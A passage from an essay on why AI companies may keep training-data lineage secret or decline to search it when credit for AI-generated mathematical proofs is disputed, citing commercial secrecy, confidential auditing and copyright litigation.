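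Companies also have a commercial reason to keep data lineage secret. It would show competitors how they mix their sources and make synthetic data, which may be worth more than any single theorem. In Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, the mathematician Jim Portegies says that AI proofs often lead people to "retreat behind closed doors" because of the commercial interest. The article's example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, whose methods were published in a peer-reviewed journal more than a year after its competition results were announced. Auditors bound by confidentiality could inspect lineage without publishing it, much as financial auditors inspect a company's accounts.

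Lawsuits may be the hardest obstacle to searching the training data, although a company is unlikely to give them as its reason for refusing. OpenAI is defending itself against copyright claims, and a search that found one mathematician's draft in the training data could become evidence in another lawsuit. A company's lawyers might well prefer not to have the search run. Thom and Buckmaster could remove part of this obstacle by agreeing in advance to use the result only to settle questions of credit, but their agreement wouldn't bind anyone else.
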